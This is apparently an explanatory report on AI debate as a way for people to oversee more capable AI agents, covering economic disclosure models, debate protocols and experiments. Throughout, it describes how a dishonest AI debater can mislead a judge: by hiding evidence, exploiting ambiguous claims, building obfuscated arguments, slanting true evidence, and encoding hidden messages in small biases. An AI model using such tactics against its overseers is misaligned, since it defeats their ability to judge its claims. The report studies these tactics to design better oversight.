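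This is because each party expects other information to move the judge towards that party's own belief. Suppose the delegate has evidence that its program is 70% likely to be safe, and the judge would put the chance at 50% without evidence. The delegate's payoff is the judge's final probability, minus any costs. Showing the evidence costs 0.15 and raises the judge's probability by 0.20, so the delegate shows it.

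Now suppose an independent source will settle the question half the time. If the delegate stays silent, it expects the judge's final probability to average 0.60, halfway between 0.70 and 0.50. If it shows the evidence, it expects 0.70. The gain from showing it is now 0.10, which is less than the cost, so the delegate stays silent. This simplified example holds the judge's reaction to silence fixed, but in the full model that reaction adjusts to the parties' behaviour.

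The effect reverses when hiding evidence is penalized. Suppose the delegate's evidence suggests a 40% chance of safety, silence leaves the judge's estimate at 50%, and the expected penalty for hiding evidence is 0.08. Alone, the delegate gains 0.10 from hiding the evidence, which exceeds the penalty, so it hides it. With the independent source, it gains only 0.05, so it shows the evidence. Kartik and colleagues proved that when hiding is penalized, an additional party always helps the judge, both through its own information and by making the others show more. When there is no penalty for hiding or showing evidence, each party shows as much as it would alone, and the judge again benefits from having both.

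Developers can influence these costs by paying for the rival's tests separately from its reward, keeping records that would later reveal a suppressed result, and penalising agents that hid one. Kartik and colleagues found that a lower disclosure cost can also hurt a judge who hears several parties, so lowering it somewhat is not enough, and the safer aim is to make hiding evidence cost more than showing it.

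### What AI agents can prove

AI agents can offer several kinds of verifiable evidence, but each kind proves less than an agent might suggest.

| Evidence | What the check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a source | The words appear there | Whether they are representative, relevant or true |
| Test run by the judge | The program passes or fails on that input | How it behaves on other inputs |
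| Machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement captures what the principal wanted |
| Log of an agent's actions | The recorded events happened, if the agent could not edit the log | Events that the log does not record |

Verifiable evidence does not include an agent's judgement that a design is elegant, a policy is fair or a research plan is promising, even if that judgement is honest and well informed. It does not include forecasts either, although an agent's record on past forecasts can qualify. Disputes about such questions often involve smaller factual questions. For example, a rival cannot prove that a research plan is bad, but it may be able to prove that the experiment has already failed elsewhere. When there are many small facts on each side, the principal might use a rule that rewards the side with more evidence, if it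 can commit to the rule.

Evidence that agents can sometimes forge still has value. Lipman gives the example of a house deed, which proves either that the person named on it has owned a house or that someone committed forgery. A log that an agent could have edited has the same weakness. The harder the log would have been to forge, the more it should persuade the judge.

### Experiments with hidden passages

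The early experiments on debate with language models gave the debaters evidence that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In the consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In the debates, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid.

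Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters for a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Software checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% without help to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without training them, for example by generating several arguments and using the one a model rated most persuasive. This made the judges more accurate, as the theory predicts when the honest side has better evidence.

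These are large gains, but the judges could have learned much of what they needed by reading the story. The experiments show that opposed agents can find and deliver useful evidence. We can infer less from them about a judge who can see all the evidence but can't follow it, which is closer to the problem of overseeing a more capable AI.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a passage that the judge could not see. When the judge saw everything, as in mathematics and science questions, the results were mixed. Elasky and colleagues found gains in most of their pairings, which is more encouraging because their judges also saw the whole problem.

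### Too few checks

A judge that can make only a few checks may do worse than one that can make none. In a small experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. The debaters had a page-long description of the country. The judge saw only the debate, but in some versions of the experiment it could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement.

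When the judge was another copy of the same model, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates without checks, 8.8% with one check, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. This judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but that version covered only 39 debates. A smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, was wrong in 18.6% of debates without checks and 26.1% with two.

The judges read the same debates in each version, so the debaters had not adapted to the checks. The harm came from how the judges used the checks and from wrong or misleading answers. Sometimes a judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. In other cases, the answering model rejected a statement by the honest debater that was at least roughly right. One judge asked whether the description said that a country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that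 the country had paid and didn't mention a dispute, but the model answered only "no".

Neither mistake is inevitable. If the judge understood what each answer meant, having the answers would not make its verdicts worse on average, as long as the debaters behaved the same way. A better checking tool would identify which part of a statement it could not confirm, and a better judge would check the claim on which the verdict depends. But debaters trained against such a judge would have a reason to fill their arguments with true statements that the judge is likely to check but that don't help it reach a verdict.

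Strategic parties can also react to the checks. Kartik and colleagues note that when a single party has to pay to show evidence, a limited amount of free information from elsewhere can leave the judge worse off. The party may rely on that information and show less of its own, as in the example with the independent source.

The judge can make a single piece of evidence more useful by fixing the order in which a party must look for it. Lipman describes a seller who can show only one feature of a product, and the same reasoning applies to the ten payment routes. A delegate that may choose which working route to demonstrate proves only that at least one works. But if the judge expects to see the first working route on a numbered list and the delegate demonstrates the fourth, the judge learns that the first three don't work. The delegate complies because skipping to a later route would suggest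 that even more routes had failed.

### True evidence that steers the judge

Evidence can support the right verdict and still give the judge a slanted picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that must show that a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, but the debater also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose evidence that establishes the danger and also hints at neglect. The judge then reaches the correct verdict without being asked to decide about maintenance.

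In a simple mathematical example, an agent must find one marked item in a list. Marked items are three times as common in one half of the list as in the other. If the agent checks places at random until it finds a marked item, its answer is always correct. The answer also gives evidence about which half has more marked items, which nobody asked for, because the item comes from that half 75% of the time. An agent that chooses where to look can use its choice of marked item to send a signal of its own.

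Holland and colleagues then analysed a debate about a long computation. One agent reports the probability of each step's result, and the other can challenge a report that is too far from the truth. The debate has to allow small errors because both agents estimate these probabilities from samples. The reporting agent can therefore shift every report slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message it is sending, without losing the debate. The amount of information this reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until the message is essentially clear.

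They propose letting the second agent challenge a run of reports for leaning in the same direction. Over 100 reports, the judge can detect a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest shift it could detect in a single report. In their analysis, an honest agent with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an agent whose shifts are large enough for this check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The check makes more work for the judge, and it targets steady shifts rather than every way of hiding a message.

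The proofs concern how much information a debate contains, not whether the judge notices it or changes its mind, so they don't show that an agent could persuade someone about the bridge's maintenance. But under ordinary debate rewards, a rival gains nothing by correcting a false impression that doesn't affect the verdict, and it may share the delegate's interest in creating one. Principals can reduce the risk by acting only on the verdict, but a principal that also draws other lessons from the debate needs someone with a reason to challenge those lessons.

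### Measuring how much the evidence proves

Developers can measure the value of evidence on tasks where they know the right answer. For each kind of false claim the delegate might make, they should record how often the rival produces a refutation that the judge accepts. They should also reward the rival when it uses forged logs, misleading quotations or badly designed tests to get the judge to reject a true claim, and record how often it succeeds.

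The ratio of these two rates measures how strongly an accepted refutation indicates a flaw. Suppose half of all programs have a flaw, and the judge accepts a refutation for 60% of the flawed programs and 3% of the sound ones. A program with an accepted refutation is then 20 times as likely to be flawed as sound. If the rival learns to forge test results and the rate for sound programs rises to 30%, a refuted program is only twice as likely to be flawed as sound. The absence of an accepted refutation is weak evidence of safety, because at the original rates about 29% of the programs without one are flawed.

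Developers should calculate the figures separately for each kind of claim, because a high average could hide the one false claim that the rival can never refute. They should then repeat the debates without the quotations, test results and other checkable evidence, and again with different limits on how many checks the judge can make. To pass, the judge must accept refutations of false claims many times more often than refutations of true ones, for every kind of claim the delegate is allowed to rely on. Its verdicts should also be clearly more accurate with the evidence than without it, and allowing a few checks should not make them less accurate than allowing none.

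## Rebuttal, cross-examination and splitting a claim into parts

The judge often can't directly check the claim that matters. It can run a single test of the payment software, but it can't check that the software handles every payment correctly. Debate protocols are meant to replace the large claim with a small one the judge can check. The debaters split the claim into parts, find a part they disagree about, split that part too, and continue until the judge can settle the dispute.

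Computer scientists usually call the two debaters Alice and Bob. Here, Alice is the delegate, who defends a claim, and Bob is the rival, who attacks it.

### One path through a large argument

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second number. Alice then claims 6 primes from 51 to 75, which is right, and 5 from 76 to 100, which is one too many. A few rounds later, she is defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins.

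The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 rounds and ends with an equally simple test. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob has no false claim to challenge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for software. The rival claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The delegate traces the function step by step, and the rival disputes one step, a call to a code library. The delegate cites the library's documentation, and the rival replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the program.

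Irving and colleagues proved a general result about this kind of game, using a computer program with limited time as the judge and debaters with unlimited computing power. Working alone, the judge can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. If someone proposes an answer, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as a sudoku. With a debate, it can settle any question in the class called PSPACE. A computer can answer these questions using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, though the calculation may take an astronomically long time.

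The result depends on Bob always finding the half that contains the error, which he can do with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to handle every question in PSPACE.

### Why extra rounds can help

A round of rebuttal helps in Krishna and Morgan's model because each expert wants only a moderate change, but it can't help when debaters care only about winning and the judge can't check what they say. In a recursive debate, where the debaters keep splitting the disputed part, the rounds help because they bring the dispute closer to something the judge can check. If the judge couldn't tell whether 91 is prime, narrowing the dispute to that question would be useless.

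Extra rounds are also unnecessary when Bob's first statement points to a fault the judge can check. This may be why rebuttals made no difference in the successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested.

The judge follows a version of Lipman and Seppi's rule and believes each claim until someone refutes it. In their model, the speakers have their evidence from the start, but in a recursive debate, Alice has to give Bob new material each time she splits a claim, because if the total is false, at least one of the parts must be false too.

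Irving and colleagues point out that this makes debate unlike most human argument. Competitive debaters lose credit if they leave any of their opponent's points unanswered. In AI debate, refuting one point has to be enough to win, or the debaters would need to discuss every branch of the argument. A judge may find this hard to accept when Alice has made one moving point and Bob has refuted a different one. The rule suits mathematical proofs, because one false step ruins them. It is less suited to a conclusion that rests on many pieces of weak evidence, which can survive losing one.

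### Cross-examination

Bob can refute Alice's claim only if its meaning stays fixed. Irving and colleagues saw how much this matters in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the right digit and the other, the liar, argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not falsify, to a judge trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit at the start. Its accuracy was only 74.4% if the liar did not have to name one and won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit.

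Words are more ambiguous than digits. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests with human debaters in which a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited the point under discussion. Suppose the delegate argues that the payment software never charges a customer twice for one order, because every payment gets its own reference number and the bank rejects a second charge with the same number. But the software actually issues a new number whenever it retries a failed charge.

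If "payment" means each attempt, the first statement is true, but the argument fails because the bank would accept a retry. If "payment" means each order, the argument works, but the first statement is false. The delegate can say it meant attempts when the rival challenges the first statement, and orders when the rival challenges the reasoning.

Barnes and Christiano's solution is to save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate later examined. Here the rival would ask, "If a charge fails and the software tries again, is that one payment or two?" If the copy answers "two", the rival attacks the reasoning, and if it answers "one", the rival attacks the first statement. If the delegate later uses the other meaning, the rival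 can show the judge the contradiction.

A lawyer questioning a witness in court has a harder job than the rival, which can put a new question to the delegate as it was when it made the statement. The witness remembers the earlier questions, can often guess where the next one is leading, and can choose the least damaging meaning for an earlier statement. The lawyer can read that statement out, but this helps only if the statement happens to settle the point.

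Contradictions also expose lies in the model of Atakan and colleagues, but there the decision maker can't tell which of the two experts lied. In cross-examination, both answers come from the same debater, so the judge doesn't need to know which one is false. But the method works only if the debater's copy can't learn what happened later in the debate. The judge must also ignore harmless inconsistencies, since an honest debater might give different answers to the same obscure question.

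Barnes and Christiano found two other tricks that needed new rules. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from weak points, so each round now follows a fixed form. Debaters state their claims and objections, and one disputed claim goes forward. Dishonest debaters also made true statements that did not support their conclusion, so in each round an honest debater can choose to argue about which answer is better, given the statements made.

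In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle even harder questions than those in PSPACE. This works as long as a person could understand each step of some argument for the right answer, even if the whole argument is exponentially long. But the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limits, which a dishonest one can exploit by making what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

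They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice claims it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't be sure which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose and he has to guess again. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the chance that he is still following a false statement after 20 rounds is about one in a million. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a small range that contains no factor, and Alice will win.

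Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that errors in his own proof would be much easier to find. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build similar arguments for every question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a substantial claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It then defends that claim with another chosen in the same way, and so on. The finished argument contains false steps, but neither debater knows where they are.

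The judge can't reject every long argument in which one side suspects a hidden flaw, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. The honest debater was almost certain of every step, and the dishonest debater gave the least certain step a 96% chance of being right. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a step. If each of 30 independent steps had a 96% chance of being right, there would be only a 29% chance that all of them were. So a dishonest debater can cast doubt on a sound argument by disputing each step by no more than four percentage points.

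Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would probably reveal any flaw. This is true if the argument is short, or if it can be wrong only when many of its parts are wrong.

### Writing out every step

One way to stop Alice hiding a flaw is to make her write down every step of her reasoning, including each point where she relies on a human judgement, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Bob checks the steps and points to one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Bob needs about as much computing power as Alice, because he can check each step as she writes it. Under suitable assumptions, an honest debater who does a reasonable amount of work can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

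The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, an AI drafts a long legal contract and a person checks only a small, fixed number of sentences. But a fixed number can still be large. Because people don't always give the same answer, one version uses the reported probabilities that Holland and colleagues analysed. If Bob challenges one, the judge answers the same question many times, and the results are compared with Alice's figure. Even when small errors in the steps add up to an equally small error in the result, the formula for this version requires more than 19 million answers to the disputed question. Constants like these are often much larger than a practical system would need.

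A later paper counts how much of a debate the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads that position, the result of the step and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most

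log₂ s + 3 bits.

That is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Choosing at random which bits to read could save at most about three. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own formula, their method needs somewhat more bits if the calculation is longer, although they describe the number as around 20 for a million-bit question, regardless of the problem's complexity.

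These numbers suggest that the judge needs little time, but they rest on the assumption that Bob has unlimited computing power. If he can't find the wrong step, the judge learns nothing from reading 23 bits. Checking a bit in the middle of a calculation is also much easier than judging whether a sentence in a contract is fair.

The main drawback of writing everything out is length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach its answer by a short route, while a version that people could check would be too long for it to produce. In the software example, the delegate would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The alternative is to return to splitting claims, which brings back the problem of arguments with hidden flaws.

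### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error, and it is negative if she got the direction wrong. She can also earn rewards during the debate by correctly predicting how Bob's estimates will conflict from one round to the next.

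Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob's quick test shows that the number is not prime, so he says that her claim is false and that each range is 99% likely to contain no factor. If Alice picks a range and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the range has no factor, which happens 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time she loses 0.99, so her average gain is zero. In the original game, where Bob has to choose a range to attack, she would win 99 times in 100.

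Bob's estimates can be wrong, as long as Alice can't predict their errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her gains from lying and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. But the proof constructs Bob's strategy by comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody has in practice. It therefore shows that a good strategy exists, but developers would have to rely on training to find it. The bound on the computing power Bob needs grows very fast with the number of parts, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

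Now suppose the number is prime, Alice is honest, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice can correctly say that 99% is too low for any range, but she gains only 0.01, because Bob disputes her conclusion by disagreeing only slightly about each part.

The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a useful reward only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing each part with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more robust argument. If Alice's conclusion requires all 100 parts to be true, ρ is 100. Her guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With three splits, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100.

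Instability can make the protocol reject a true claim, but it does not help Alice win with a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. In July 2026 they corrected an error in their main theorem's definition of stability.

### Checking parts at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts, which are combined by a rule everyone has agreed on, and says which parts are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters. Alice then splits that part, and this repeats until the parts are simple enough for a person to check the one Bob picked.

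In their example, an AI system writes a research paper and has to justify one of its assumptions. Under the agreed rule, the assumption is acceptable if more than half of published papers are correct and support it. Alice claims that two thirds of the papers meet this test. If the assumption is in fact unacceptable, at most half of them do, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob checks a random paper from those she listed, so his chance of catching a lie is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If he checks 11 papers this way, he has about a 96% chance of catching at least one lie.

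Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 50 of them support her. If even one of those 50 claims is false, the majority reverses. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the false one, and a single random check would find it only 2% of the time. The protocol instead lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

The number of papers Alice claims makes a large difference:

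| Papers claimed, out of 99 | Fewest false claims if her conclusion is wrong | Bob's chance of catching a lie with one check | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Sensitivity is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, Bob gives each part i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. For every set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

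ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q).

Bob then picks each part with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she lied about are together enough to change the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1 and Bob's chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ. Each paper gets a weight of 1/17 when Alice claims 66 papers, for a total of 3.9, and a weight of 1 when she claims 50.

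Bob only needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, not which of her statements are false, so a rival that knows much less than the delegate might still be useful. But an honest Alice must know the answer to every part Bob might pick and be able to find an argument that isn't too sensitive.

Lies are harder to catch when a claim has to be split several times. Deciding whether a single paper is correct may take another debate, and deciding whether its data are reliable may take one more. If Alice is lying, Bob's chance of still following a lie after d splits is at least 1/ρ^d. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and three splits, this minimum is 1/64. At that rate, the principal would need 191 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her at least once. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 final questions in an argument split three times, into 99 parts each time.

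The principal could also run a single debate with a larger penalty. If Bob catches one lie in 64 and never defeats an honest claim, Alice gains nothing on average by lying as long as the penalty for losing is at least 63 times her gain from an undetected lie.

The safety of payment software may be a difficult case. If the software is safe only when all of its 1,000 functions are correct, the sensitivity is 1,000. Alice could lower it by adding independent safeguards. If any one of three safeguards would prevent double charging, the argument has a sensitivity of 1, because the conclusion is false only if Alice is lying about all three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for the rest.

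### Honesty as the best reply

The protocol of Li and colleagues also has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honestly following the rules is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question.

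This removes a difficulty with cheap talk, where the parties may settle on babbling even if a revealing equilibrium exists. When honesty is a dominant strategy, a debater has a reason to be honest whatever it expects its opponent to do. Debaters still have to learn the strategy in training, but Li and colleagues expect this to be easier than training Bob to respond to Alice's particular way of lying.

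They also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different. To reach the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, Bob and the judge together need at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

human judgements. For a sensitivity of 4, three splits and a 5% chance of error, this is 58. The limit applies even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument from the start. It counts Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so it does not contradict the finding that the judge may need to read very little.

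The limit assumes that we can learn about human judgement only by asking questions and seeing the answers. A better protocol would have to exploit some pattern in how people judge or some weakness in Alice. Li and colleagues doubt that the strongest methods from computer science would carry over, because these methods would require something like reading the code behind a person's judgement.

### What the protocols supply and what they assume

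The four protocols ask different things of the rival, and each except the first gives up on some true claims:

| Protocol | What Bob must do | True claims that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | Find a false part | None within PSPACE, if both debaters have unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Check the steps Alice writes out | Those with arguments too long to write out |
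| Prover-estimator debate | Give estimates whose errors Alice can't predict | Those with only sensitive arguments |
| Sensitivity-based debate | Work out which parts matter and pick one at random | Those with only sensitive arguments |

The protocols meet some of the conditions from economics by structuring the argument and supplying some of the evidence. Splitting claims gives the rival specific statements to refute, and the last two protocols also reduce what it needs to know. The protocols assume that the agents care about winning and that the principal will stick to the rules, including the rule that an overly sensitive argument loses. The principal may find that rule hard to apply when exactly 50 of 99 papers do support the claim and nobody has found an error.

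All of them also rely on correct answers to the final question. This matches Lipman's assumption that the defendant can disprove any false amount. The version of doubly-efficient debate for noisy judges allows individual answers to vary, but it still treats the average answer as correct.

Even rare mistakes matter when debate catches few lies. Suppose people answer 1% of final questions wrongly, at random, and the argument has a sensitivity of 4 and three splits. A true claim then loses 1% of debates, while a false one may lose only 2.5%. If the principal ran 191 debates and rejected any claim that lost even once, it would reject 85% of true claims. It could instead use the share of debates a claim loses to judge whether the claim is true, but it would need about 900 debates to keep the chances of rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one each below 5%.

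More debates don't help if people consistently get certain questions wrong. A dishonest Alice chooses how to split her claim, so she can try to make each false part end in one of those questions. Bob may then pick a false part and still lose.

### Testing whether disputes narrow to the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models follow these theories. Developers could test this by giving a trained delegate false conclusions to defend on tasks with known answers, and rewarding it for arguments whose flaw neither it nor the rival can find. They should record how often the final question concerns a false statement, and compare that with the rate expected if the rival picked statements at random. If the rival does no better than random, they should plan for the number of debates that random picking requires.

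They should separately measure how often people answer the final questions wrongly. The questions should come from these debates rather than a general test, because the delegate will have steered towards the ones people find hardest. Even with these mistakes, false claims need to lose clearly more often than true ones.

Developers should also have the delegate argue for true claims like those the principal needs to decide. They should then calculate the sensitivity and depth of its arguments. If a typical safety claim about the payment software has a sensitivity of 20 and needs four splits, ρ^d is 20^4, or 160,000. The principal would then need a sturdier design for the software, a proof that a computer can check, or some other way to decide.

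## Whether the principal can commit to a decision rule

A decision rule influences advisers only if they expect the principal to follow it. By the time the rule applies, following it may look foolish, for example when it requires the principal to reject a program that probably works. Advisers who think the principal will back down respond to the decision they expect rather than to the announced rule.

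### A threat nobody would carry out

Suppose the spender and the saver from the public project example are extremists, with biases of +0.6 and −0.6, and report separately. The saver reports 0.50 and the spender reports 0.55, so at least one of them is lying. A spender who saw 0.50 would gain from any action between 0.50 and 1.70. A saver who saw 0.55 would gain from any action between −0.65 and 0.55. Every action between 0 and 1 therefore rewards at least one of the two possible lies. The principal cannot credibly punish both, because the state always lies between 0 and 1 and the principal would never choose an action outside that range, whatever it believed.

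A principal that can commit to a rule can announce that if the two reports differ at all, it will spend 3, three times the most that any project could need. An honest report leaves the spender 0.6 from its ideal, while spending 3 would leave it at least 1.4 away. The saver would dislike 3 even more. So each adviser does best by telling the truth if the other does, and the principal learns the state exactly.

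The threat leads to large losses if the advisers sometimes make honest mistakes. Spending 3 gives the principal an average loss of about 6.3, compared with only 1/12 from ignoring both advisers and spending 1/2. If innocent disagreements occur more than about 1.3% of the time, the principal would do better without any advice. The threat also permits other equilibria. If each adviser expects the other to report 0.50 whatever the state is, both will report 0.50 to avoid the punishment.

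If a debate consists only of cheap talk, the principal cannot make it informative by committing to a decision rule, because the proof that such a debate is uninformative also covers binding rules. A binding rule becomes useful once the side that is right has better evidence than the other side.

### Announcing which arguments win

Heckett and Conitzer assume that the principal can bind itself to any rule and ask how often it will still choose the wrong side. In their minimum wage example, 32 cases support the right side and 8 support the wrong one. If the politician ranks single cases at random and each economist submits one, the side holding the top-ranked of the 40 cases wins, so the wrong side wins 8 times in 40. If the economists submit sets of four, as before, the wrong side wins only about 70 times in 36,030.

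Larger sets magnify the stronger side's advantage, but they help much less when the two sides are nearly equal:

| Cases each side submits | Wrong side wins, 32 cases against 8 | Wrong side wins, 22 cases against 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.19% | 29% |
| 8 | About 1 in 10.5 million | 12% |

Asking each side for nine cases would settle the first dispute, because the weaker side doesn't have nine. The ranking is useful because the politician has time to check only a few cases.

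More generally, suppose the side that should win always has at least m possible submissions and the other side has at most n. Some ranking then limits the wrong side's chance of winning to n/(m + n). If the right side has a hundred times as many submissions, it loses at most about 1% of the time. If the agents can't see each other's available arguments, no other kind of rule can do much better in general. Heckett and Conitzer constructed cases in which every rule picks the wrong side with probability at least n/(2m), which is 0.5% in the example above.

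The principal can do much better if each agent knows what the other could submit. The politician highlights a small share of the possible sets at random, about 0.45% in the example. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance and publishes which of the two wins. The stronger economist has about 162 highlighted sets on average and the weaker one has 0.3. If the weaker economist has one, each of the stronger economist's highlighted sets has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly does. Heckett and Conitzer calculated that the wrong side wins at most 0.0035% of the time. As m/n grows, their upper bound on the error rate falls faster than 1/(m/n)^k for any fixed k.

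The stronger economist needs to know its opponent's options to pick the right reply, and extra arguments can't make up for not knowing them. Suppose three arguments beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The side that should lose has one of them, and the side that should win has only the one that beats it. A rule that picks the side with the winning argument is always right. Now suppose the side that should win has all three arguments but can't tell which one its opponent has. Every rule then picks the wrong side at least one time in six. This is a reason to let the rival in an AI debate see the delegate's evidence before choosing its own.

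Finding the best rule is hard. Heckett and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a debate has a perfect rule is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem quickly. They turned a standard logic puzzle, in which the solver must find values that make a list of conditions true, into a debate that has a perfect rule only if the puzzle has a solution. Measuring the error of a given rule is easier, because the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. But the problem can be very large. With 200 historical periods to choose from, a complete table of verdicts for the minimum wage example would have about 65 million rows and as many columns.

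With a random ranking, the principal doesn't have to search for a perfect rule, and a short formula that gives each set a number could replace the table. The agents would then have to search for their own best submissions. If the stronger economist had time to check only 70 of its 35,960 sets, as many as the weaker one has, it would win no more often than its rival. With a very large supply of arguments, the contest could reward computing power instead of better evidence. Heckett and Conitzer leave open when agents will respond well to a rule compressed this way.

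Some rules are also impossible to enforce when debaters speak in turn. The judge hears only the rival's reply to the delegate's actual opening, so the verdict can't depend on how the rival would have replied to a different one. Their paper also leaves open whether similar limits on the error hold under this restriction.

### When the principal would follow the rule anyway

The politician has a reason to keep using the random ranking after reading the submissions. The ranking has nothing to do with wages, but because each economist submits their best-ranked case, the ranks are evidence of which side has more cases. Suppose one side's case outranks 99% of the possible cases and the other side's outranks 90%. This result is about (0.99/0.90)²⁴, or ten times, as likely if the first side has the 32 cases than if the second side does. A politician who began with no opinion would therefore want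 to side with the first economist even without having promised to. The announcement is still necessary, because the economists won't submit their best-ranked cases unless they know the ranking and expect it to count.

Several theorems give conditions under which a principal gains nothing from being able to commit. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A Study in the Pragmatics of Persuasion*, studied a speaker who always wants a request accepted and a listener who wants to accept it only if it is justified. The statements available to the speaker depend on the true state, so they are a form of evidence. They proved that for any rule that minimises the listener's mistakes, there is an equilibrium in which the listener would want to follow it after hearing the speaker.

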